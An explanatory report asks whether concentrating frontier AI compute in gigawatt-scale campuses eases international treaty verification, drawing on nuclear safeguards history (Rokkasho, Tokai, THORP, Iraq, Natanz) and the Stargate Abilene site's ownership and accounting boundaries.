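# Do dedicated gigawatt-scale AI campuses make frontier computing easier to declare and verify?

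## What a verifier needs to know about an AI data center

An AI data center houses large numbers of AI chips, which are processors specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Some of the largest are dedicated campuses, which are sites of one or more buildings that a company built mainly to run AI chips, originally for one developer. Examples are Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which the AI company xAI built, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Other work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) happens in shared facilities, which are data centers or cloud regions that run AI work alongside other computing or for several customers. Sites in the research organization Epoch AI's public database range from under 50 megawatts of power to more than one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). One gigawatt is enough to power a mid-sized city.

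According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), states have begun to consider international agreements on AI, and an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each party can tell if the others comply. The verifier is the party that checks compliance, whether an international inspectorate or a rival government. Its work might become easier if frontier AI were concentrated in a few gigawatt-scale campuses, and there are two rival expectations about this.

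The hopeful view is that a large, single-purpose site is easy to find, mark off and watch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives most of the reasons for this view. Large-scale AI development needs substantial physical equipment, often in big data centers, and this equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Computing capacity is also measurable, and few companies have enough of it to develop frontier AI.

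The other expectation is that if the big sites were strictly controlled, violations would use capacity dispersed across ordinary-looking facilities. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements or their verification and found that the proposals focus more on stopping misuse inside monitored facilities than on finding capacity outside them. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

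### Clusters, power and computing capacity

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, over many steps. An AI training cluster is a group of AI chips that share this job over a fast network. In a common arrangement, each group of chips processes its own portion of the data and works out how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results before the next step.

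Builders have usually placed the chips close together because of the volume of this traffic. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each correction takes up two bytes. A full set of corrections is then two terabytes, which a single line of 100 gigabits per second would need 160 seconds to carry. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle for most of the run. Inside a hall, thousands of short links can carry the data in parallel. Low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange data far less often, makes it less necessary to keep the chips together. Proximity also matters less once training ends, because copies of a finished model can answer users' requests from many places without much contact with one another.

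In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish the cluster, which is the computing equipment, from the data center, which is the facility around it, because one data center can host several clusters. They also count chips at many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. They analyze "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, though they think a practical threshold might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips.

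A site's size can be given as IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment uses, or as total facility power, which also includes cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI's 99 sites had a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts and a total facility capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Overhead adds 20 to 50 percent to the IT figure, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A campus with 1,000 megawatts of IT power could therefore have a facility capacity of 1,200 to 1,500 megawatts. If the 60 to 80 percent applies to the whole facility, its average draw could be anywhere from 720 to 1,200 megawatts. An undeclared load of a hundred megawatts would fit within that range, so an electricity bill alone is weak evidence that a declaration is complete.

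Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI measures in 8-bit operations per second. The unit is used because chips differ so much that a bare count is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents, from four types of TPU, on 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by two thirds, while computing capacity would grow by a factor of about four and a half. A declaration that specified only the site's power would therefore soon be a poor guide to its computing capacity, even if the power figure remained accurate.

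### Owner, operator and user

An AI data center can involve up to three parties: the owner of the chips, the operator of the site, and the user whose AI work the chips perform. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI names Google as the owner but marks the user, Google's own laboratory Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Outsiders cannot confirm who uses the chips even though the two belong to the same corporate group. Epoch AI acknowledges in its account of its methods that satellite and aerial images can leave both owner and user unclear.

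The roles also determine who has to report what, and who is to blame if the report is false. Either the cloud provider or its customer may be responsible for a violation on rented chips. Baker and colleagues suggest partly addressing this with a duty to report, under which a provider that could reasonably have noticed a violation but did not report it would itself come under suspicion.

### Declarations and how inspectors would check them

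A declaration is a state's or company's formal statement of what a site contains, who runs it and what it is for. Under the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organizations would declare both their ownership and their use of large clusters. A declaration for an imaginary site might state that Hall 3 holds 40,000 chips of a named type, company A owns them, company B runs the building, and company C is training a language model on them from March to June.

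Information about use is much more sensitive than information about ownership, since it would include model weights (the trained parameters), training data and code. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to examine this material with confidentiality-preserving technology, which would let them test for compliance without seeing the secrets. They worry less about disclosing ownership, and point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

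Inspectors also need to know the boundaries of what they are checking. An accounting unit is a bounded area whose contents the declaring party lists and the inspectors check as one, modeled on the "material balance area" in nuclear safeguards. On a dedicated campus, the unit could be the whole fenced site or a single hall. In a shared facility, the AI chips may occupy a few rows among ordinary servers, and the boundary might have to follow racks and network cables instead of walls. A campus-sized unit allows chips to move between halls without being recorded, but making each hall a separate unit requires someone to record every transfer.

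Design information verification means checking a facility's layout against its declared plans, during construction and afterwards. Nuclear inspectors use it to rule out hidden rooms and piping, and Baker and colleagues propose using it to rule out rooms that could hold undeclared chips. If a data center's plans show four halls, for instance, an inspector who visits before the walls are closed might notice power cables and cooling pipes leading to a fifth. A new campus offers that opportunity, but an old cloud facility whose owner installs AI chips years after it opened mostly does not. Baker and colleagues list the method only as a supplement, among measures too limited in scope or too easy to circumvent to support a verification system on their own.

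### Declared uses, known sites and unknown sites

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing that the rules require. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that it strengthened its checks on completeness in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities at undeclared locations. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and arrived at three tasks for AI verification: checking declared uses, checking for undeclared uses of known clusters, and checking for undeclared clusters.

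To check that declared uses are correct, the verifier has to establish that a developer did the training or deployment it reported and that this work followed the rules, for instance that the model had passed a required safety test. The size of a campus probably matters less for this than the variety of work on it. Chips in a shared facility may train models for one customer, answer requests for another and run scientific simulations for a third, and the framework requires checks on declared non-AI work as well. A site should have fewer uses to check while it has only one developer.

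To check a known cluster for undeclared uses, inspectors would compare the work its chips could have done with the work declared, perhaps with the help of devices that record network traffic or power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data center. The developer would later have to match its declared workloads to that record. This method depends on monitoring every cable that crosses the data center's boundary, which is presumably easier at a single-purpose site.

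However, a campus's scale makes small percentage errors more serious. One percent of a campus with 1,000 megawatts of IT power is 10 megawatts, which supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion. A 1 percent error is therefore equivalent to a sizable data center. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors would leave significant margins of error, and consider the sensors suitable mainly where a relatively small undeclared fraction is not a major concern.

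The search for unknown clusters covers standalone sites and also clusters hidden inside known data centers, which Baker and colleagues place under the same heading because the equipment itself is missing from the declarations. For standalone sites, size makes an enormous difference, and Koopmanschap and Barten trace it through the cooling equipment:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a building of roughly 2,000 square meters needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building that small.
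- At 1,000, air-cooled chillers are enough, and these also stand on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- At 100, the whole facility fits into a 12-meter container and has no distinctive exterior.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that deliberate concealment would make detection harder, so they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also lists the spread of computing over several smaller sites as a weakness of remote detection.

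A gigawatt is a hundred times the 10-megawatt mark, so most of the gain in visibility comes at sites far smaller than the famous ones. A 100-megawatt cloud facility should be about as hard to overlook as Colossus, although its AI chips may be harder to distinguish from its other equipment. A large campus also reveals nothing about small sites elsewhere, though it could help indirectly if it left fewer chips for them.

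These differences matter because a rational violator would choose the least risky route. Baker and colleagues infer that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest task. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching misuse at a declared campus and a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the overall chance of detection would be about 30 percent. Raising the figure for the campus to 99 percent would not change that. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is an approximation, since a hidden site may cost more and a violator could combine small violations of several kinds. The rule also assumes that the hidden site is big enough. If a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips in one place, a hidden hall of 5,000 is no substitute, and controlling the large campuses achieves a great deal. It achieves much less if 5,000 chips are enough or if many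 small halls can work together.

### Four things to declare

A declaration could cover four items, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

- **Location** is the easiest to check from outside. Analysts can see large buildings in satellite images and use construction permits to learn how far a site will expand. Chips can move after a visit, though, so a correct address for the building is not yet a correct address for the chips.
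- **Chip count** is open to estimates from cooling equipment, power and the chips available at the time. A firm figure requires access. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could record a unique identifier on each chip and match it against the declared inventory.
- **User** depends on contracts and access records more than on anything visible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks based on the location of hardware.
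- **Workload** is what the chips are computing, and it is the hardest to confirm. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs before a visit to a data center could expose an unauthorized training run.

No international agreement that requires such declarations appears to be in force. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026) still refers to agreements that restrict frontier AI as proposals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says an international reporting system is under discussion, in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware and building a data center that all sides trust. For now, outsiders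 learn about individual sites mainly from permits, company documents and satellite images.

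## Very large nuclear plants and undeclared small ones

Over several decades, nuclear inspectors have tried to account for plutonium at very large declared plants, and more than once they have learned late about plants that a government had not declared.

The most demanding declared plant so far is Rokkasho, in northern Japan. It is a reprocessing plant, designed to dissolve 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel or in weapons. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that before Rokkasho the IAEA had never had to inspect a plant close to that size. The agency started from its experience at a German plant at Karlsruhe, which handled about 30 tonnes a year, and a Japanese one at Tokai, which handled about 100.

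Rokkasho has not yet entered commercial service. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, announced a 27th postponement in 2024, and the safety regulator was still reviewing the detailed design in May 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) describes a plan to extract the plant's first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal year 2027. Rokkasho is therefore evidence of what inspectors thought a very large plant would need, while the record of actual discrepancies comes from older plants.

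### Closing a material balance

Operators and inspectors keep track of plutonium much as a shop keeps track of stock. For each material balance area, they calculate how much plutonium should be left at the end of a period, usually a year. The operator then cleans out the equipment and measures how much is there. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

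Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg as product and waste. Its records should show 200 kg left at the end of the year. If the operator finds only 150 kg, 50 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or a measurement may be wrong.

Measurements are often slightly wrong because the plutonium is in solution. At the start of the process, the operator collects dissolved fuel in a tank, measures its volume and analyzes a sample for concentration. Random errors partly cancel out over many batches, but a systematic error recurs in every batch, so the total error grows with the amount processed. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe such a fault at Rokkasho. Sheaths around the measuring tubes in the input tank trapped air bubbles and made the pressure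 readings wrong. The operator had built an exact copy of the tank for testing, but the fault appeared only during commissioning, and cutting the sheaths away was slow and expensive.

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity" and aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts 8 kg at about 0.1 percent of Rokkasho's annual throughput, which implies roughly 8 tonnes a year. The IAEA's expected measurement uncertainty for a reprocessing plant was 1 percent in both 1990 and 2001. One percent of Rokkasho's annual throughput is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

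The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of cases, they have to set the alarm threshold at 132 kg, which is 1.645 times the uncertainty. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be twice that, about 263 kg. Lyman cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that gave 246 kg, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. A diversion of 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

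The same formula gives very different results for smaller plants:

| Plant | Plutonium per year | Error at 1% | Loss detectable with 95% probability | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg | 1.2 |
| Tokai | about 690 kg | 7 kg | 23 kg | 2.8 |
| Rokkasho | about 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

The Tokai row is based on the plant's long-run average, applied to 100 tonnes of fuel. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from 1,003 tonnes of fuel. The figure for Rokkasho may be somewhat high. In its current plan, the operator expects 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of fuel in fiscal year 2030, and doubling that gives 6.4 tonnes at full capacity. The detectable loss would then be about 211 kg, still 26 significant quantities.

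### What inspectors added at Rokkasho

Between 1988 and 1992, a forum of more than 50 specialists, funded largely by the Japanese government, worked on how to inspect a plant of this size. The forum recognized that measurements alone would not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity in time. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the inspection plan therefore centered on continuous monitoring of the process, supported by several other measures.

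Inspectors began checking the design while the plant was under construction. They could not check everything, so they ranked the features by importance and examined all of some and small random samples of others. They traced critical pipes and checked randomly chosen cells (the shielded rooms that hold the process equipment) again just before builders closed them for good. A laser scanner recorded the layout so that inspectors could look for changes later. Inspectors also took part in calibrating just under 100 tanks and observed three full calibration runs for the most important ones.

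The plant has about 70 surveillance cameras and more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems, along with seals and other tamper-indicating devices. Cameras and seals give inspectors some assurance that material has not moved since they last measured it. But reviewing the footage takes so much time that Johnson and Ehinger recommend using fewer cameras in future plants.

An on-site laboratory lets inspectors analyze samples without sending them to Austria. Johnson and Ehinger describe it as a joint facility of the IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate, and say that one of its benefits is a lower risk of tampering. Lyman says that the IAEA has to share the laboratory with the plant's operator, and that this could allow tampering.

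Inspectors also planned to check the material in process about every ten days. More frequent accounting helps because less plutonium passes through in each period. In one week, an 8-tonne plant would process about 160 kg, and a 1 percent error would be 1.6 kg. The detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. However, a full inventory takes about a week, so for weekly checks the operator has to estimate what is in the pipes and pumps while the plant is running, which adds errors that this calculation leaves out. Someone who took 1 kg a week would also stay below the weekly threshold, though inspectors might notice a pattern over several months.

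All this was expensive, and Johnson and Ehinger say that the IAEA cannot afford safeguards at a large commercial plant unless the state and the operator share the cost. Early access to the plans helped less than it should have, because the operator's contracts made design changes difficult and the IAEA could not yet say in detail what it needed. Lyman points out that none of the reports he had seen on Rokkasho's safeguards claimed that the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals. He also notes that its designers considered open cooperation from Japan and the operator the most important factor in its success, and an inspectorate could not count on that cooperation in a hostile state.

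Karlsruhe was easier for inspectors in one respect. Ehinger and Johnson report that the plant was small enough for inspectors to learn their way around, and that its paper strip charts showed whether a process was running normally. But it still needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. Matching Rokkasho's output would take about 27 plants of that size, and each would presumably need similar coverage. Concentration saves inspectors a great deal of duplicated work, but it does not reduce the percentage error in the accounts.

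### Discrepancies at Tokai and THORP

At Tokai, a discrepancy built up over 25 years. It was the gap between the plutonium that power plants calculated they had sent in spent fuel and the plutonium that the reprocessing plant measured after dissolving it. By September 2002 the gap had reached 206 kg, or more than 25 significant quantities. Japan's science ministry, in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), explained most of it:

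- 106 kg had flowed into waste tanks with the water used to wash filters, and so had bypassed the tank where the plant measured its input.
- 29 kg had disappeared through radioactive decay.
- 12 kg had stuck to discarded fuel cladding.

That left 59 kg, or about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation. Lyman questions how the ministry could be so precise about plutonium in waste, which is very hard to measure.

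UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* says that the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 and agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste tanks. The ministry published its final figures in April 2003 and conceded that the correction had taken too long. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted plutonium, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone had. But the remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not justify that confidence. The ministry also relied on surveillance, inspections and checks of the plant's design.

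A nearby fuel factory shows what resolving such a discrepancy can take. By 1994 it had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. Measurements from outside the equipment were uncertain by about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so they could not rule out a diversion of 8 kg. Lyman reports that the IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work boxes, but that the operator refused until the dispute became public. The operator then shut down the factory and spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had fallen below 10 kg.

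In 2001, officials from the operator of THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, and from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of its accounting tanks later leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, though staff should have caught it much sooner. Lyman estimates that 83 cubic meters of solution containing 190 kg of plutonium leaked, all of which collected inside the plant. The plant's safeguards department noticed an anomaly in its figures in March 2005, before any safety instrument gave a warning, and staff confirmed the leak a month later.

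### Iraq, Natanz and Fordow

These discrepancies all arose at sites inspectors already knew about. In Iraq and Iran, the more serious problem was undeclared activity.

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, which they used to uncover a large secret uranium enrichment program. In June 1991, an inspection team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research center that the IAEA had been inspecting for years. Inspectors had visited the buildings that held declared material, while Iraq did the secret work in others nearby. Inspectors could therefore miss undeclared work even at a site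 they already knew about.

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA officials visited in February 2003. The plant was large, with room in its underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to report the plant. The older reporting rule required a state to submit design information only about six months before a facility began operating. Ehinger and Johnson criticize this rule because facilities were already built by then, and inspectors had to fit their equipment in afterwards.

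Fordow was much smaller, with space for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009. A few days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had already been watching the site.

In all three cases, the secret work came to light through extraordinary postwar inspection powers, an opposition group and foreign intelligence, rather than through routine accounting at declared plants. This supports the pessimistic view that better control of large sites does little to reveal others. Natanz complicates that view, because Iran kept a very large plant there undeclared during construction.

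The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997 and that states can adopt on top of their ordinary safeguards agreements. The ordinary agreements focus on nuclear material, but the Protocol also requires states to declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting, and can collect dust samples, which may contain traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. With these powers, inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

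The Protocol binds only states that accept it, and Iran was not applying it when Fordow came to light. It also does not identify where inspectors should look. Lyman noted in 2005 that the IAEA's head of safeguards had conceded that the extra authority could not ensure the discovery of all undeclared activities. If a state has adopted the Protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared work, the agency may allow itself more time to detect a diversion from a declared plant. Lyman worried that this relaxed the checks on material that could supply a hidden facility.

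### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Nuclear safeguards inspectors can count separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and identify them by serial number, but they have to measure bulk material, such as plutonium in solution. AI chips are items, so an inspector can establish whether a particular chip is there. A campus with 400,000 chips therefore has no equivalent of the 1 percent uncertainty in Rokkasho's tanks.

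A larger inventory does take more work to check. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 declared chips are missing, inspectors would have to check a random sample of about 1,200 chips at a site that declares 400,000, but only 29 at a site that declares 10,000. Checking 1,200 chips is still feasible, whereas no number of samples at Rokkasho would remove a systematic error in the input tank.

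This calculation assumes that inspectors can reach every chip, that the serial numbers are genuine and that nobody moves chips between halls during the visit. Replacements would also need records, because if 5 percent of the chips on the larger site failed each year, 20,000 would leave and 20,000 would arrive. The sample could reveal only missing chips. To find extra ones, inspectors would have to search the building, as they would have had to do at Tuwaitha. Data center halls are easier to revisit than Rokkasho's cells, which become contaminated once the plant is operating.

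An inventory would be almost enough to verify some rules. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a cap on the computing capacity a party may own does not require checking how it uses the chips. The verifier would need declarations of ownership and confidence that there were no undeclared clusters. A large campus suits such a rule well.

Rules about use are harder to verify because they cover what chips do over time. A chip that spent last week on a forbidden training run may look the same today as one that was idle. When inspectors compare the computing that chips could have done with the computing declared, the error is again proportional to the total. If they could account for all but 1 percent of what 400,000 chips did, the unexplained computing would equal the work of 4,000 chips running for the whole period.

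How much measurement error matters depends on the size of a meaningful violation. At Rokkasho, the threshold for concern is 8 kg of plutonium, only a tenth of the measurement error. An error of 4,000 chips could hide a training run that needed 2,000, but would do little to hide one that needed 100,000. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold.

Unexplained computing is also harder to investigate afterwards than missing nuclear material. At Tokai, investigators could return to the waste tanks years later and find most of the missing plutonium. Computing leaves no such material behind, so inspectors depend on records made at the time. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data users send to and receive from a model would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running it. Because the data may be sensitive, they suggest developers could keep it for only a few days when there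 are no discrepancies. An anomaly that took eight months to notice, as at THORP, would then be almost impossible to trace.

If an anomaly appeared in time, the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate more intensively or, in an extreme case, demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips. Baker and colleagues warn that such a pause could be very expensive. The dispute over the fuel factory near Tokai suggests that an operator might resist, and the operator of a gigawatt campus would have a strong financial reason to.

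A hidden enrichment plant can leave uranium particles that inspectors may find long after the equipment has gone, whereas a hidden data center leaves no comparable trace once its owner removes the chips. However, a hidden AI site needs a source of chips, just as a hidden enrichment plant needs a source of uranium. Reliable inventories at declared campuses would make it difficult to take chips from there, but they would not cover chips that had never entered a declared site.

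## Stargate at Abilene: one campus, several responsible companies

Before inspectors can inventory a campus, someone has to decide where it ends and which company is responsible for the inventory. The contracts for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, are more complicated than its physical layout of eight large buildings on about 1,000 acres (400 hectares). Four companies have a role in the site, not counting investors, and a fifth is building next door.

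Stargate is a $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank as partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers seven American sites, and Abilene is the furthest along. Abilene ranks third by IT power and second by computing capacity among the data centers Epoch AI knows of. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports Oracle's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there.

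### From the landowner to the user

The land is part of a campus developed by Lancium, an energy technology company. Lancium's plans for the site included purpose-built substations, according to Pulse 2.0's *Lancium*. WTOP reports that the developers originally wanted to mine cryptocurrency there and changed their designs after ChatGPT set off an AI boom. Crusoe, a data center developer, started construction in June 2024 under a ground lease negotiated by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. It financed the buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025).

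Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) reports that the eight buildings contain 32 data halls and that the whole campus has one long-term tenant, described only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler". Baxtel's *OpenAI* identifies the tenant as Oracle, which leases the buildings from Crusoe and runs the capacity for OpenAI. Oracle also owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

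It is less clear who the operator is. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) says that Oracle operates the facilities as part of its cloud business, while Epoch AI describes Oracle as the chip owner and not the facility operator. Crusoe probably runs the power and cooling, and Oracle the computers. If a declaration form had only one line for "operator", the two companies would have to decide which of them should fill it in.

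The chain of contracts has also changed in a way that satellite images would not show. Data Center Dynamics reports that, under the original plan, Oracle would have leased the site to Microsoft, which would have provided it to OpenAI. Microsoft, once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, would have been a fifth company in the chain, between the owner of the chips and their user.

So no single company could vouch for everything an inspectorate would want to know. Crusoe has the building plans and could support design information verification. Oracle can list the chips, and OpenAI knows what it computes on them. Lancium may have to answer for the land and some of the electrical equipment. Baker and colleagues' scheme asks organizations to declare the clusters they own or use, so Oracle and OpenAI would have to make declarations. Crusoe owns neither the chips nor the AI work, so it might not have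 to declare anything, though it would be the company most likely to know about an extra hall.

Oracle may not always own the chips in its buildings either. Constellation Research reports that one of Oracle's chief executives told investors the company had developed a "bring your own hardware" arrangement to spread the cost of equipment. If a customer used it at Abilene, racks in the same hall would have different owners.

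### The dropped expansion and Microsoft's two buildings

OpenAI and Oracle considered expanding the site from 1.2 gigawatts of total facility power to about 2, but dropped the idea in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes an unsigned lease for another 600 megawatts and gives several reported reasons for dropping it: financing talks had failed, winter weather had disrupted the liquid cooling and taken buildings offline for several days, and power for the expansion was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Rubin. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said only that the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

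Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its statement dealt with the existing campus and a wider agreement to build 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI at other sites, neither of which was in doubt. According to Tom's Hardware, a Bloomberg reporter replied that the wider agreement was going ahead but the expansion lease was not. Both sides could be right because they used "Abilene" to mean different areas of land.

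Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the vacant plot and had approached Meta about leasing it, apparently to keep a rival's chips out. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced that the buildings there would be for Microsoft. A declaration filed in February that named OpenAI as the future user would have been out of date within weeks, before any of the buildings went up.

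Microsoft's project has two buildings, each with 336 megawatts of IT power, and a 900-megawatt power plant. Crusoe expects to switch on the first building in mid-2027 and expects all ten buildings to eventually total 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, but WTOP notes that the two companies increasingly develop AI separately.

The original campus is almost finished. Oracle said on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, totaling 618 megawatts. It gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that they began operating around November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. On November 20, Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete", according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. These sources don't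 establish whether six, seven or eight buildings were in full use at the start of December 2026.

### Three places to draw the boundary

An inspectorate's accounting unit could be a single building, the eight-building OpenAI-Oracle campus, or the whole tract, including Microsoft's buildings. The capacities below are Epoch AI's estimates and projections, and those for the tract assume that both projects are complete.

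| Accounting unit | IT power | H100-equivalents | Who would have to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Oracle building | 103 MW | 127,000 | Oracle and OpenAI |
| OpenAI-Oracle campus | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Oracle and OpenAI, with Crusoe for the layout and power supply |
| Whole tract | 1,496 MW | 2,500,000 | All of these and Microsoft, perhaps with Lancium |

Separate accounts for each building are best for tracing a discrepancy, because inspectors would know which building to search if chips went missing. But separate accounts would not reduce the number of chips inspectors need to check. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing from a building that should hold 50,000, inspectors would need to check about 150. For eight buildings, that adds up to about 1,200 chips, the same number they would need to check to notice 1,000 missing from the campus as a whole.

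Building accounts are much worse for rules about the size of a training run. Suppose a rule required notice of any run on more than 500,000 H100-equivalents. No Oracle building comes near that, so a run spread over five of them could appear in the accounts as five unremarkable jobs. Transfers between buildings could also cause counting errors. If inspectors counted Building 1 on Monday and Building 3 on Thursday, chips moved from Building 1 to Building 3 on Tuesday would appear in both totals, and chips moved the other way would appear in neither. Inspectors could freeze movements during the count or match serial numbers afterwards.

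Buildings also differ greatly in computing capacity. Epoch AI projects 1,481,000 H100-equivalents for Microsoft's two buildings, or about 740,000 in each. Each would have nearly three quarters of the capacity of the eight-building campus next door. A rule that treated every building as one unit would require eight accounts for that campus but only two for Microsoft's buildings, even though Microsoft's would have more capacity in total.

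If the OpenAI-Oracle campus were the unit, one declaration would cover a run across several buildings. This boundary also suits the power supply, since the buildings share substations and a gas plant. But if chips were moved to a neighboring building outside the boundary, the campus account could show at most that they had left. The declarations could also count chips twice. If Oracle declared 1,019,000 H100-equivalents as owner, OpenAI declared the same chips as user, and the inspectorate added up the company totals, the campus would appear to have more than two million.

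If one boundary enclosed the whole tract, transfers between the neighbors would count as internal movements, and inspectors could look for undeclared equipment in any of the ten buildings. Such access would address the problem at Tuwaitha, where Iraq used buildings close to those that inspectors were visiting. But if inspectors found 10,000 more chips than declared, they could not tell from the total alone whether to question Oracle or Microsoft. Both companies would also have to contribute to one account without revealing commercial secrets. A national or company-wide declaration might also count Microsoft's chips a second time.

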